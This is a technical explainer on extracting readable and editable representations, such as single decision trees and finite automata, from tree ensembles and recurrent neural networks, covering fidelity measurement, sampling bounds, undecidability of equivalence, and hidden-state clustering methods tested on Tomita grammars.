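# Readable and editable representations of recurrent networks and model ensembles

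## What the problem asks for, and the models it concerns

Many machine-learning models predict well, but nobody can follow their calculations. Researchers can extract a second form of such a model, such as a tree of tests, a set of rules or a small state machine, that a person can read, run and change by hand. Work on these forms dates from the early 1990s and largely concerns recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, and tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many small models. The trained network or ensemble is the original model, and the readable form is an intermediate representation between it and the person.

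Suppose a bank decides on loans by a vote among 500 decision trees. A credit officer wants to see the logic behind the votes and add a rule that refuses loans to anyone who already owes more than £10,000. Or suppose a hospital runs a recurrent network over each patient's record, entry by entry, to flag patients at risk. A doctor notices that a cancelled prescription still causes patients to be flagged and wants to remove only that effect. The officer and the doctor know what they want to change but can't find where in the model to change it.

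### Tree ensembles

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests. Each internal node tests a feature (is income at least £30,000?), each branch is one outcome of the test, and each leaf holds a label such as "approve". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that every path from the root to a leaf amounts to a classification rule, such as "if income is below £30,000 and debt is above £10,000, then refuse". An input reaches exactly one leaf, so the rules of a tree never conflict. A free-standing set of rules can assign two labels to the same input, and its designer must resolve such conflicts, often by ordering the rules. Readers then can't interpret a rule without reading the ones before it.

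A tree ensemble combines many trees. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) trained many versions of a predictor on resampled copies of the data, then averaged their outputs to predict a number or took a plurality vote to predict a class. His later method, the random forest, also restricts each split to a random selection of features. Boosting fits each new tree to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum $F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_M(x)$.

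A committee of three very small trees shows the difficulty. The first tree votes to approve a loan if income is at least £30,000, the second if existing debt is at most £10,000, and the third if the applicant has held a job for at least two years. The majority decides, so the bank lends to anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions. No single tree contains this policy, which results from counting the votes. If a credit officer wants to refuse everyone with debt above £10,000, there is nothing to correct in the second tree, because it already votes to refuse them, but the other two trees can outvote it.

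Real ensembles have the same problem and are too large to inspect. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) counts 32,000 rules in a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep. It also quotes Breiman, who compared reading a random forest to delving into "the tangled web that generated a plurality vote from 100 trees". *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) notes that the training procedure is easy enough to understand, but the resulting forest is hard to read because it has many deep trees.

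### Recurrent networks and finite automata

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates after each step:

$$h(t) = g(h(t-1), x(t))$$

Here $x(t)$ is the element that arrives at step $t$, $h(t-1)$ is the hidden state from the step before, and $g$ is a fixed function whose weights come from training. After the last element the network computes its answer from the final hidden state. In the networks that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied, the update for the $i$-th number in the vector is

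$$h_i(t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_j(t-1)\, x_k(t)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Exactly one of the inputs $x_k$ equals 1 at any step, the one that corresponds to the current symbol, and the rest are 0. Each symbol thus picks out its own table of weights, which turns the old vector into the new one.

Suppose the task is to accept a sequence of 0s and 1s if it contains an even number of 1s. A network built by hand for this could use a single number as its hidden state. The number would start at 0 and flip between 0 and 1 whenever a 1 arrives. On the sequence 1011, it would go through 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 would mean that the count is odd. A trained network usually spreads the distinction between even and odd over several numbers, which may mean nothing individually, and the value of each at step 40 depends on everything in the first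 39 steps. The network also uses the same weights at every step of every sequence, so changing one weight can change its behavior on many inputs.

The hand-built network is really a finite automaton in disguise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them according to each input symbol and accepts or rejects the sequence by the state in which it ends. The automaton for an even number of 1s has two states:

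| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 | If the sequence ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | stay in Even | go to Odd | accept |
| Odd | stay in Odd | go to Even | reject |

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) formally defines an automaton as an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function that assigns a next state to every pair of state and symbol. The table above contains all five. A stricter task, which also requires an even number of 0s, needs four states. It is one of the seven Tomita grammars, small languages that researchers have long used to test extraction methods.

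A hidden state can take a continuous range of values, but an automaton has only a few states. Extraction therefore works to the extent that the network's hidden-state vectors fall into a limited number of groups within which the differences do not matter. This assumption may fail, and the automaton is then a surrogate, a representation that only approximates the original model.

### Same behaviour, comprehension, modification

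The credit officer and the doctor need an intermediate representation that behaves as the original model does and that a person can understand and edit by hand, with effects the person can predict.

For the committee of three trees, a single tree with six leaves meets all three demands. It tests income first, then debt, and tests the job only if the first two results conflict. It gives the same answer as the committee for every applicant. The officer can also see at once which leaf to change for the new policy. The leaf for applicants with sufficient income, too much debt and a steady job changes from "approve" to "refuse", and decisions for all other applicants stay the same.

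A representation can easily meet two of the three requirements and fail the third. A tree that tests only income is simple to read and edit, but it agrees with the committee on only six of the eight combinations of answers. For a forest of 500 trees, a single tree with the same behaviour may need an enormous number of leaves. Each leaf can still be edited with an exactly known effect, but no person could understand the whole tree's logic. An analyst who has worked out that the bank lends on two conditions out of three could write that in the manual. The sentence would be correct and clear, but rewriting it would not change any loans.

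Much of what companies call explanation measures the influence of a model's inputs rather than producing a model that people can read. In the Bank of England's survey of 118 British financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the most popular methods were feature importance (72%), which ranks inputs by their influence on the predictions, and Shapley values (64%), which calculate each input's contribution by considering all combinations of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues class techniques that only chart a model's sensitivity to its inputs as inspection, and reserve "model explanation" for methods that return a second, comprehensible predictor. In the committee example, if the three conditions are equally common and independent, each gets a third of the total importance, but the same would be true if the bank required all three conditions or only one. The scores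 can alert an auditor to a feature that should play no part, but nobody can decide a loan application with them, and they contain no decision rule to edit.

### Replacing the model or writing the edit back

Once the officer has changed the leaf, the bank can run the edited tree and stop using the committee. Giles, Miller and colleagues observed in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an extracted automaton can likewise be used without the network. In many of their tests it did better than the network on unseen sequences, because small errors built up in the network over long inputs, which doesn't happen in an automaton. Such an automaton no longer behaves quite as the network does, which is a defect if the user wanted the network's decisions but not if the user wanted the right ones.

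The alternative is writing back, which means changing the original model so that it follows the edited representation. This is attractive when the representation is only a surrogate and the original handles many cases that the surrogate misses. It is also harder, even for three trees. If the bank tries to enforce the debt rule by adding two more copies of the debt tree, that tree controls three of the five votes, and the bank starts lending to people with low debt, low income and no steady job, whom it used to refuse. Adding one copy and treating a tie as a refusal gives the intended policy. With 500 trees or a matrix of weights, nobody finds such a repair by trial and error.

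### Origins and present use

Treating a neural network as an automaton goes back at least to Marvin Minsky's work in the 1960s, according to Wang and colleagues. Practical methods for extracting automata from trained recurrent networks appeared around 1991. Giles and colleagues grouped hidden states into the states of an automaton, and *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991) demonstrated another method. Omlin and Giles already recognized that rules could be extracted from a network and partial knowledge inserted before training. For ensembles, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed "born again trees" in 1996, single trees that replace a whole ensemble. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the name for a stricter aim, finding the smallest single tree that matches the ensemble on every input.

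Tree ensembles are still in everyday use in 2026. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) describes boosted trees as a strong and widely used baseline for tabular data, although large neural networks built for tables now compete with them. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distils such networks into boosted trees that run on ordinary processors. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking customers, relies on XGBoost, a common boosted-tree library. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, boosted models made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, compared with 10% for transformers, the architecture behind chatbots. The survey lists recurrent networks only among other types in use and doesn't give their share, so it is harder to tell how widely they are used.

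### Explaining a model or training a readable one

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where decisions deeply affect people's lives, developers should train a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model everywhere would equal it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

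The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. A tree or an automaton can give the same output as the original on every input and still differ from it in form, as the six-leaf tree does, and form is what the reader cares about. It would make the original superfluous, but replacing the original is one of the aims. Rudin also objects that a surrogate can reach the same predictions through different features, which matters a good deal for editing. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-offending. Because race correlates with age and criminal record, a surrogate could imitate such a score fairly well with a rule about race, even if the score did not use race. Deleting that rule would then correct a fault that the original did not have.

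Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but reading the results and then repairing the data brought significant gains. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* cites the same opinion for credit decisions. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has since proposed that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no readable model comes close in accuracy.

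The evidence from Liu and colleagues is less one-sided. They predicted household income from survey answers and measured the share of the variation each model explained. A small tree with four rules reached 0.28 and a boosted ensemble reached 0.55, although four rules make a weak baseline. Ten rules extracted from the ensemble reached 0.50. So a readable model nearly as good as the black box did exist, as Rudin would expect, but they needed the black box to find it. Her claim about accuracy is also weakest for the raw sequences that recurrent networks process, whose features seldom have a meaning of their own.

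The practical reply to Rudin is that an accurate model often exists already. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* shares her preference for readable models, but gives the massive investment in black boxes as one reason after-the-fact explanation persists. Building a replacement also takes data, and Guidotti and colleagues point out that the data used to train a black box are generally unknown in real life. Many firms depend on models they did not build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 edition of the British survey, third parties supplied the AI in 53% of the systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they knew these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*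 (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. The survey covered AI of every kind, and about 100 firms completed it.

A firm in this position may have no training data to build a readable model from, but it can usually feed inputs to the supplier's model and record the outputs. Some extraction methods need only these input-output pairs. The firm could then edit the extracted model and run it in place of the original. Writing the edit back into the original would be harder, because the supplier holds the weights or trees.

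## Measuring how closely the readable version matches the model

Anyone who plans to edit an extracted tree or automaton, or to run it in place of the original, first needs to know how often the two give the same output. For an original model $M$, a representation $R$ and inputs $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$, fidelity is

$$\text{fidelity}_D(R, M) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,R(x) = M(x)\,]$$

Fidelity does not depend on the true answers, so a representation that matches the model on every input, including its mistakes, has a fidelity of 100%. The disagreement rate is 1 minus the fidelity. For two automata, *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) defines this rate as the total probability of the sequences that one accepts and the other rejects.

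### The choice of inputs

The tree that tests only income disagrees with the committee of three about applicants who have enough income but too much debt and no steady job, and about applicants who have too little income but low debt and a steady job. If all eight combinations of income, debt and employment are equally likely, the tree's fidelity is 75%. If those two kinds of applicant make up only 4% of the bank's customers, its fidelity on the bank's records is 96%. If the bank then advertised to low earners with steady jobs, the figure would drop again, even though neither model had changed.

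Agreement on test data is evidence that the readable version matches the model on similar inputs. Random inputs also cover unusual combinations, but many of them would never occur in use. The claim that the two agree on all inputs is stronger and does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. A single counterexample refutes it, and if the possible inputs are unlimited, testing a finite sample cannot prove it.

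It is impossible to sample uniformly from the infinite set of possible sequences. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the usual practice of drawing random strings up to a length limit, and recommends testing on longer strings than those used for extraction. Random strings can be misleading when a grammar accepts very few of them. The first Tomita grammar accepts only sequences made entirely of 1s, which make up about one in a million random sequences of 20 symbols. An automaton that rejects everything would therefore match a correct network almost perfectly. A tester can balance the sample between accepted and rejected sequences, but the result then measures agreement on the balanced sample rather than on random strings.

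Some studies instead count how often extraction recovers the exact automaton for the language the network had to learn. This measures accuracy rather than how closely the automaton matches the network, because the correct automaton disagrees with the network wherever the network has learned the language imperfectly. Marzouk also treats an automaton's size as part of its quality, since a large enough automaton can match any finite test set perfectly.

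Some methods never query the model on part of its inputs. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, studied how to extract grammars for nested sequences such as balanced brackets. The earlier method they build on treats every unbalanced sequence as rejected without querying the model. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, this produced an automaton with 2 states. When they queried the model on unbalanced sequences as well, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states. The two extracted grammars agreed on every well-formed input in a random sample, so a test on only such inputs would have missed the difference.

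### Agreement by chance

Suppose a fraud model outputs "no" for 95% of transactions. A representation that always outputs "no" has 95% fidelity and contains no information about fraud. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$, which is the fidelity, with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if the two gave their labels independently, each at its usual rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c \Pr[M(x)=c]\,\Pr[R(x)=c]$$

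For the representation that always outputs "no", $p_e = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$, so kappa is 0. A representation that outputs "yes" for 5% of transactions, including half of those the model flags, misses 2.5% of all transactions and wrongly flags another 2.5%. Its fidelity is also 95%, but its $p_e$ is 0.905 and its kappa is about 0.47. Full agreement gives a kappa of 1.

In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) extracted automata from networks that classify texts as positive or negative. They put the fidelity of an earlier method on such tasks at about 70%, even on the training data. Their automata, which attach probabilities to the transitions, raised average fidelity on real-world datasets from below 60% to over 90%. If a network labels half the texts positive, correcting for chance agreement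 turns a fidelity of 60% into a kappa of only 0.2, and 90% into 0.8.

### What a clean sample proves

A sample without disagreements does not show that there are none. If $R$ and $M$ disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent draws all miss the disagreement is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

If the readable version and the model disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent draws show no disagreement is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $\delta$ once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. After $n$ draws with no disagreement, a tester can therefore state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the disagreement rate is below $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For 300 draws and 95% confidence, the bound is $3.0/300$, or about 1%. A bank that decides 200,000 applications a year could still have almost 2,000 on which the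 two differ. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 draws with no disagreement.

Some extraction algorithms propose one automaton after another and test each, which gives a wrong automaton repeated chances to pass by luck. Da Silva and Yovine therefore increase the sample for the $i$-th test to

$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\Big)$$

The added term halves the permitted probability of error with each successive test, so the total stays below $\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, the first test needs 369 draws and the tenth needs 993. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) derives the same formula for a different learning algorithm.

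The bound holds only if the samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and were not used to build the representation. Da Silva and Yovine also record any unbalanced sequences that the model accepts among the queries their algorithm makes. One such sequence proves that no grammar of the intended kind fits the model, but they point out that finding none does not bound how common such sequences are.

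The same caution applies to tests of the network itself. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a network on balanced parentheses until it seemed perfect on more than 44,000 training sequences. A directed search for counterexamples then found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. The bound doesn't apply to training data. For 44,000 fresh draws it would be below 0.01%, but the network could still accept such a sequence.

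### Errors over many steps

When a representation imitates a network step by step, small errors add up. If it matches each step with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, it matches a whole run of $T$ steps with probability $p^T$. If $p = 0.99$, it matches a run of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. To match 95% of such runs, it would need $p \approx 0.9995$.

Real errors are seldom independent, and their effect on the final output depends on the task. Suppose an automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even has an independent 1% chance of updating its state incorrectly at each step. One error makes every later state wrong until another error cancels it. After 100 steps, the final output is right if the number of errors is even, which has probability $(1 + 0.98^{100})/2 \approx 0.57$, little better than chance. With the same error rate, an automaton whose output depends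 only on the last symbol would be right 99% of the time at any length. High accuracy on single steps or short sequences is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on long ones unless the tester knows how errors carry forward.

### The same outputs from different variables

Suppose that 99% of the bank's applicants have either both a steady job and a company pension or neither. A tree that tests for the pension instead of the job then agrees with the committee on at least 99% of applicants, although none of the committee's trees uses pensions. It has high output similarity but lower structural similarity (agreement in the variables and structure used). Rudin gives a similar example of a surrogate that uses race.

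Many procedures fit the surrogate using only the model's outputs on a sample. If two features nearly always occur together in that sample, a test on either gives almost the same outputs, and chance variation in the data determines which one the surrogate uses. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, score agreement in outputs and agreement in variables separately. In one of their simulations, the surrogate with the closest predictions had low structural similarity.

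A tester can show that the readable version uses the wrong variable by trying inputs that the sample lacks, such as applicants with a pension but no steady job. If two models depend on different features, their outputs must differ for some combination of feature values, though perhaps only for applicants who rarely or never turn up.

In a recurrent network, the structure to compare is the set of internal states. Every language that a finite automaton can recognize has a unique smallest automaton, in which two beginnings of a sequence lead to the same state if every continuation gives them the same outcome. A network can produce the right output on every sequence and still have several separate groups of hidden states where this automaton has one state. The automaton then predicts the outputs correctly but does not match the network's internal states, which matters when transferring an edit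 from the automaton back to the network.

### When an exact comparison is possible

Showing that two models agree on all inputs requires a proof. When a tree ensemble and a single tree do agree, a proof always exists in principle, because the trees' thresholds divide the inputs into a finite number of cells and each model's output is constant within a cell. The committee has eight cells, but 500 deep trees have far too many to list. For two deterministic finite automata, an algorithm can decide whether they agree on all inputs in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of states.

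Equivalence between a recurrent network and an automaton is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) compares recurrent language models, which assign a weight to every string, with automata whose transitions carry weights or probabilities. Its main result is that equivalence is undecidable for networks with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

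The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem). A recurrent network can simulate any program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden state. Marzouk and de la Higuera take a single-state automaton that gives a string of $n$ identical letters the weight $1/2^{n+1}$, and build a network that assigns the same weights for as long as the simulated program runs. If the program stops, one number in the hidden state changes from 0 to 1, and the weights the network assigns change too. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the program never stops. It follows that no algorithm can compute any distance between them in general, since a distance of zero would mean equivalence.

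| Question about a network and a probabilistic automaton | Networks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do they give equal weights to all strings? | ReLU, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | ReLU, unlimited precision | not computable |
| Do they give equal weights to all strings up to a length limit? | ReLU, unlimited precision | EXP-hard: no polynomial-time algorithm exists |
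| Do their probabilities for some string differ by more than $c$? | weights form a probability distribution, any computable activation | decidable |
| Do they differ by more than $c$ on a string up to a length limit? | the same, including LSTM and GRU networks and finite precision | NP-hard: no polynomial-time algorithm is known |

LSTM and GRU networks are common recurrent designs with gates that control what the hidden state retains. The one plainly positive answer in the table depends on the probabilities adding up to 1. An algorithm can go through the strings until those it has checked account for at least $1-c$ of the total probability under both the network and the automaton. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ under both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than $c$.

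This procedure always ends, but it may take very long, and there is no general way to check whether it applies. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had already proved that it is undecidable whether two ReLU networks are equivalent. As Marzouk and de la Higuera note, it also showed that it is undecidable whether a ReLU network's weights form a probability distribution.

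Checking a match is no easier for networks that only accept or reject strings. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that it is undecidable whether such a ReLU network accepts any string, so no algorithm can always tell whether the network agrees with an automaton that rejects everything. Related questions remain hard even for narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks at most four neurons wide that update their state repeatedly without new input. The problem of whether the state ever enters a given region is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, and at least NP-hard if it is limited.

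These proofs all concern the worst case, and the undecidability results also assume unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has a finite number of possible hidden states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle. But a hidden state made of 100 32-bit numbers can take up to $2^{3200}$ values, and the network in Marzouk and de la Higuera's NP-hardness proof needs only 2 bits per number. A particular trained network may still be easy to compare with its automaton. Without a proof for that network, testers have to rely on samples and directed searches for counterexamples.

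### Scoring an edited representation

After an edit, the representation is supposed to differ from the original model, so its fidelity falls if the edit works. The remedy is to measure two things separately. Let $E$ be the set of inputs to which the edit applies, $g(x)$ the output it demands there, and $R'$ the edited representation:

$$\text{intended change} = \Pr[R'(x) = g(x) \mid x \in E]$$

$$\text{preservation} = \Pr[R'(x) = M(x) \mid x \notin E]$$

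Suppose that 2% of the bank's applicants have sufficient income, a steady job and too much debt. The committee approves all of them and the new rule refuses them. Suppose also that the representation matched the committee perfectly before the edit. Four possible results are:

| Result of the edit | Fidelity to the original | Intended change (2% of inputs) | Preservation (98% of inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
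| Works as planned | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Has no effect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Works, but alters 1% of other decisions | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Fails, and alters 2% of other decisions | 98% | 0% | 98% |

If the edits are ranked by fidelity alone, the edit with no effect comes first, and the perfect edit ties with the one that fails and does damage. Using a single score to compare the edited tree with the intended decisions only partly fixes this, because the edit with no effect would still score 98%.

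The two parts also need separate samples. Among 300 random applicants, only about six fall under the rule. If all six pass, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 39%, since $(1-0.39)^6 \approx 0.05$. The bank should draw 300 applicants from the 2% the rule covers and another 300 from the rest. If the original model already followed the rule in some cases, the tester should leave those out of the first score, because an edit that changed nothing would still get credit for them.

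With a surrogate, some of the disagreement with $M$ outside $E$ existed before the edit. Comparing $R'$ with the unedited representation shows what the edit changed, and comparing it with $M$ gives the total disagreement. For automata, the comparison between the edited and unedited versions can be exact. A program runs both versions side by side on the same symbols and looks for reachable pairs of states in which one version accepts and the other rejects. Each pair yields a sequence whose outcome the edit changed. For the doctor who wants the network to ignore cancelled prescriptions, any such sequence without a cancelled prescription is an unwanted side effect.

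## Building an automaton by grouping a recurrent network's hidden states

The oldest way to extract an automaton from a recurrent network is to treat hidden states that lie close together as one state. Wang and colleagues set out steps that most methods of this kind share:

1. Run the trained network on many sequences and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded vectors into groups. Each group becomes a state of the automaton.
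3. For each group and symbol, count which groups the network moved to, and draw a transition to the most frequent one.
4. Mark a group as accepting if the network accepts most of the sequences that end in it.
5. Merge any states that no continuation can tell apart. Standard minimization algorithms do this without changing the automaton's output on any sequence.

### The procedure on a small network

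Take a network with two hidden units that accepts sequences with an even number of 1s. It starts at (1, 0) and accepts if the first number ends above 0.5. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the first number changes as follows, and the second is always 1 minus the first:

$$h_1(t) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(3\,(h_1(t-1) - h_2(t-1))\big) & \text{on reading 0}\\ \sigma\big(3\,(h_2(t-1) - h_1(t-1))\big) & \text{on reading 1}\end{cases}$$

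On the sequence 1011 the network goes through these hidden states:

| Symbol read | Hidden state | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1.00, 0.00) | even |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.95) | odd |
| 0 | (0.06, 0.94) | odd |
| 1 | (0.93, 0.07) | even |
| 1 | (0.07, 0.93) | odd |

No vector occurs twice, but each lies near (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its larger component stays above 0.92 however long the sequence. If the program sorts the vectors into these two groups, every 0 leads back to the same group and every 1 leads to the other. Only the group near (1, 0) accepts, so the result is the two-state automaton that accepts sequences with an even number of 1s.

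With three groups, the program might put the starting vector in a group of its own. Like the even group, that group accepts, goes to the even group on 0 and goes to the odd group on 1, so minimization merges the two and the extra group does no harm here. With only one group, the automaton gives every sequence the same answer, and no later step can fix that.

In larger networks, a group that is too coarse contains vectors that move to different groups on the same symbol. The network is deterministic, but the automaton's transitions now seem random. The program keeps the more common transition, so the automaton can go wrong whenever the network takes the other. John Kolen objected in 1994 that finer groups might not fix this, because two nearby hidden states can move apart exponentially fast.

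### Ways of forming the groups

Giles and colleagues cut the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, a step called quantization. In the small network, a cut at 0.5 gives four cells, and the network visits two of them. A network with $N$ units has $q^N$ cells. With $q = 2$, that is 256 cells for 8 units and about $10^{60}$ for 200 units, but a program needs to store only the cells that the network visits. The cuts are also placed without regard to the data, so one may split a natural group.

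K-means clustering instead places the groups where the hidden-state vectors lie. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The number of groups no longer depends on the number of hidden units, but the analyst has to choose $K$ before knowing how many states the automaton needs.

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) avoids that choice. The method first builds a tree of all the prefixes of the sampled sequences. Each node stores the network's hidden state after that prefix and its decision to accept or reject. This tree reproduces the network's decisions on the sample but never accepts a sequence outside it. The method then merges two nodes if the network gives both the same decision and the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds $1-\kappa$. Merging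 a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop, which allows the automaton to process sequences of any length.

In the small network, the sequences 0 and 11 lead to hidden states whose cosine similarity is above 0.99, so their nodes merge when $\kappa = 0.01$. The cosine similarity for 0 and 1 is about 0.1, so their nodes stay separate. On the second Tomita grammar, which accepts only repetitions of "10", Merrill and Tsilivis found that $\kappa = 0.5$ merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty sequence. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization reduced to two. A threshold that is too strict is safer than one that is too loose, just as a large $K$ is safer than a small one, because minimization can remove redundant states but cannot undo a wrong merge.

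### Results on the Tomita grammars

Wang and colleagues tested k-means on the seven Tomita grammars. For each grammar, they trained ten networks, each from a different random starting hidden state, on strings of 3 to 15 symbols until every network classified all the test strings correctly. They then extracted an automaton from each network with every $K$ from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per grammar. They counted an automaton as correct only if it made no errors on the test strings.

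The success rate was 100% for the first grammar, 50% for the third and 75% on average. The third grammar concerns odd runs of 1s and the runs of 0s that follow them. Its smallest automaton has five states, so extractions with three or four groups could not succeed. Once $K$ was large enough, the starting hidden state made little difference. These results are a fair reply to Kolen for small languages that a finite automaton can recognize, but they don't show what happens in networks trained on anything else.

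On the fourth grammar, which forbids three 0s in a row, accuracy and fidelity differed greatly. After 40 passes through the training data, one network classified every short test string correctly but only about 1% of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly. It therefore agreed with the network only where the network was right, so its fidelity on long strings was about 1%.

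Merrill and Tsilivis extracted automata from networks with 100 hidden units, using only 300 strings per extraction and repeating each extraction with five random samples. State merging recovered the correct automaton for the first six grammars every time. For the seventh, which allows at most four alternating runs of symbols, it did so in three of five attempts and averaged 99.6% accuracy. K-means with 20 groups also recovered the first six but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh, where its automaton had shrunk to a single state. Near-perfect scores are a minimum requirement here, because each method had access to the network's hidden states and had at most a few automaton states to find.

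Merrill and Tsilivis also found that extraction becomes easier if training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes. Their networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. On the sixth grammar, a network needed far fewer strings for a correct extraction after 20 passes than after 2, although it was perfect on the test strings both times. The number of states left before minimization also tended to fall with further training on the first six grammars. They tentatively suggest that training keeps enlarging the weights, which pushes each hidden unit towards one of its two extreme values. A network whose units took only those values would have finitely many hidden states and would already be an automaton.

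### How states merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched the merging happen on the task of tracking whether the number of 1s is even. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on all sequences of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training sequence, so the network had in effect memorized its data. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge until their number was finite, and at that point the network became accurate on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

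Nothing in the training rewards the network for long sequences, so the merging needs another cause. Suppose two sequences call for the same output, and the network already handles the first correctly. A small change in the hidden state changes the output only a little. Moving the second sequence's hidden state towards the first therefore brings its output closer to the right answer, and is sometimes the quickest way to reduce the error. In their simplified model of two nearby hidden states, the two merge only if every continuation in the training data calls for the same output after both sequences, and if

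$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter sequence, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $G$, which is below 1, measures how much the initial weights shrink distances between hidden states at each step, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's design. If $G = 0.5$ and $n = 0$, the right-hand side is $4N$ for sequences of 2 symbols and $256N$ for sequences of 8. Sequences merge more readily when they are longer, when there is more data, and when the initial weights are smaller.

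The experiments fit this account. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. Many pairs of short sequences that could have merged did not, and the final automaton had far more states than the two it needed until it was minimized. With too little data or larger initial weights, the network never left the memorizing stage. K-means would still divide such a network's hidden states into $K$ groups, but the resulting automaton would not correspond to anything in the network.

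### Networks trained to have few states

A designer who controls the training can make the states explicit. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, give the network $k$ vectors $s_1, \dots, s_k$, which it learns along with its weights. At each step the network computes a provisional hidden state $u_t$ and replaces it with a weighted average of these vectors:

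$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, the average approaches a single $s_i$. In the limit, the network is exactly a finite automaton, provided the hidden state is its only memory. The program can then read the states off the trained model without clustering. The method recovered the smallest correct automaton for Tomita grammars 1 to 4 and 7, and the network used only as many of its 50 available states as it needed. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert left out grammars 5 and 6 because an ordinary network did not learn them within an hour.

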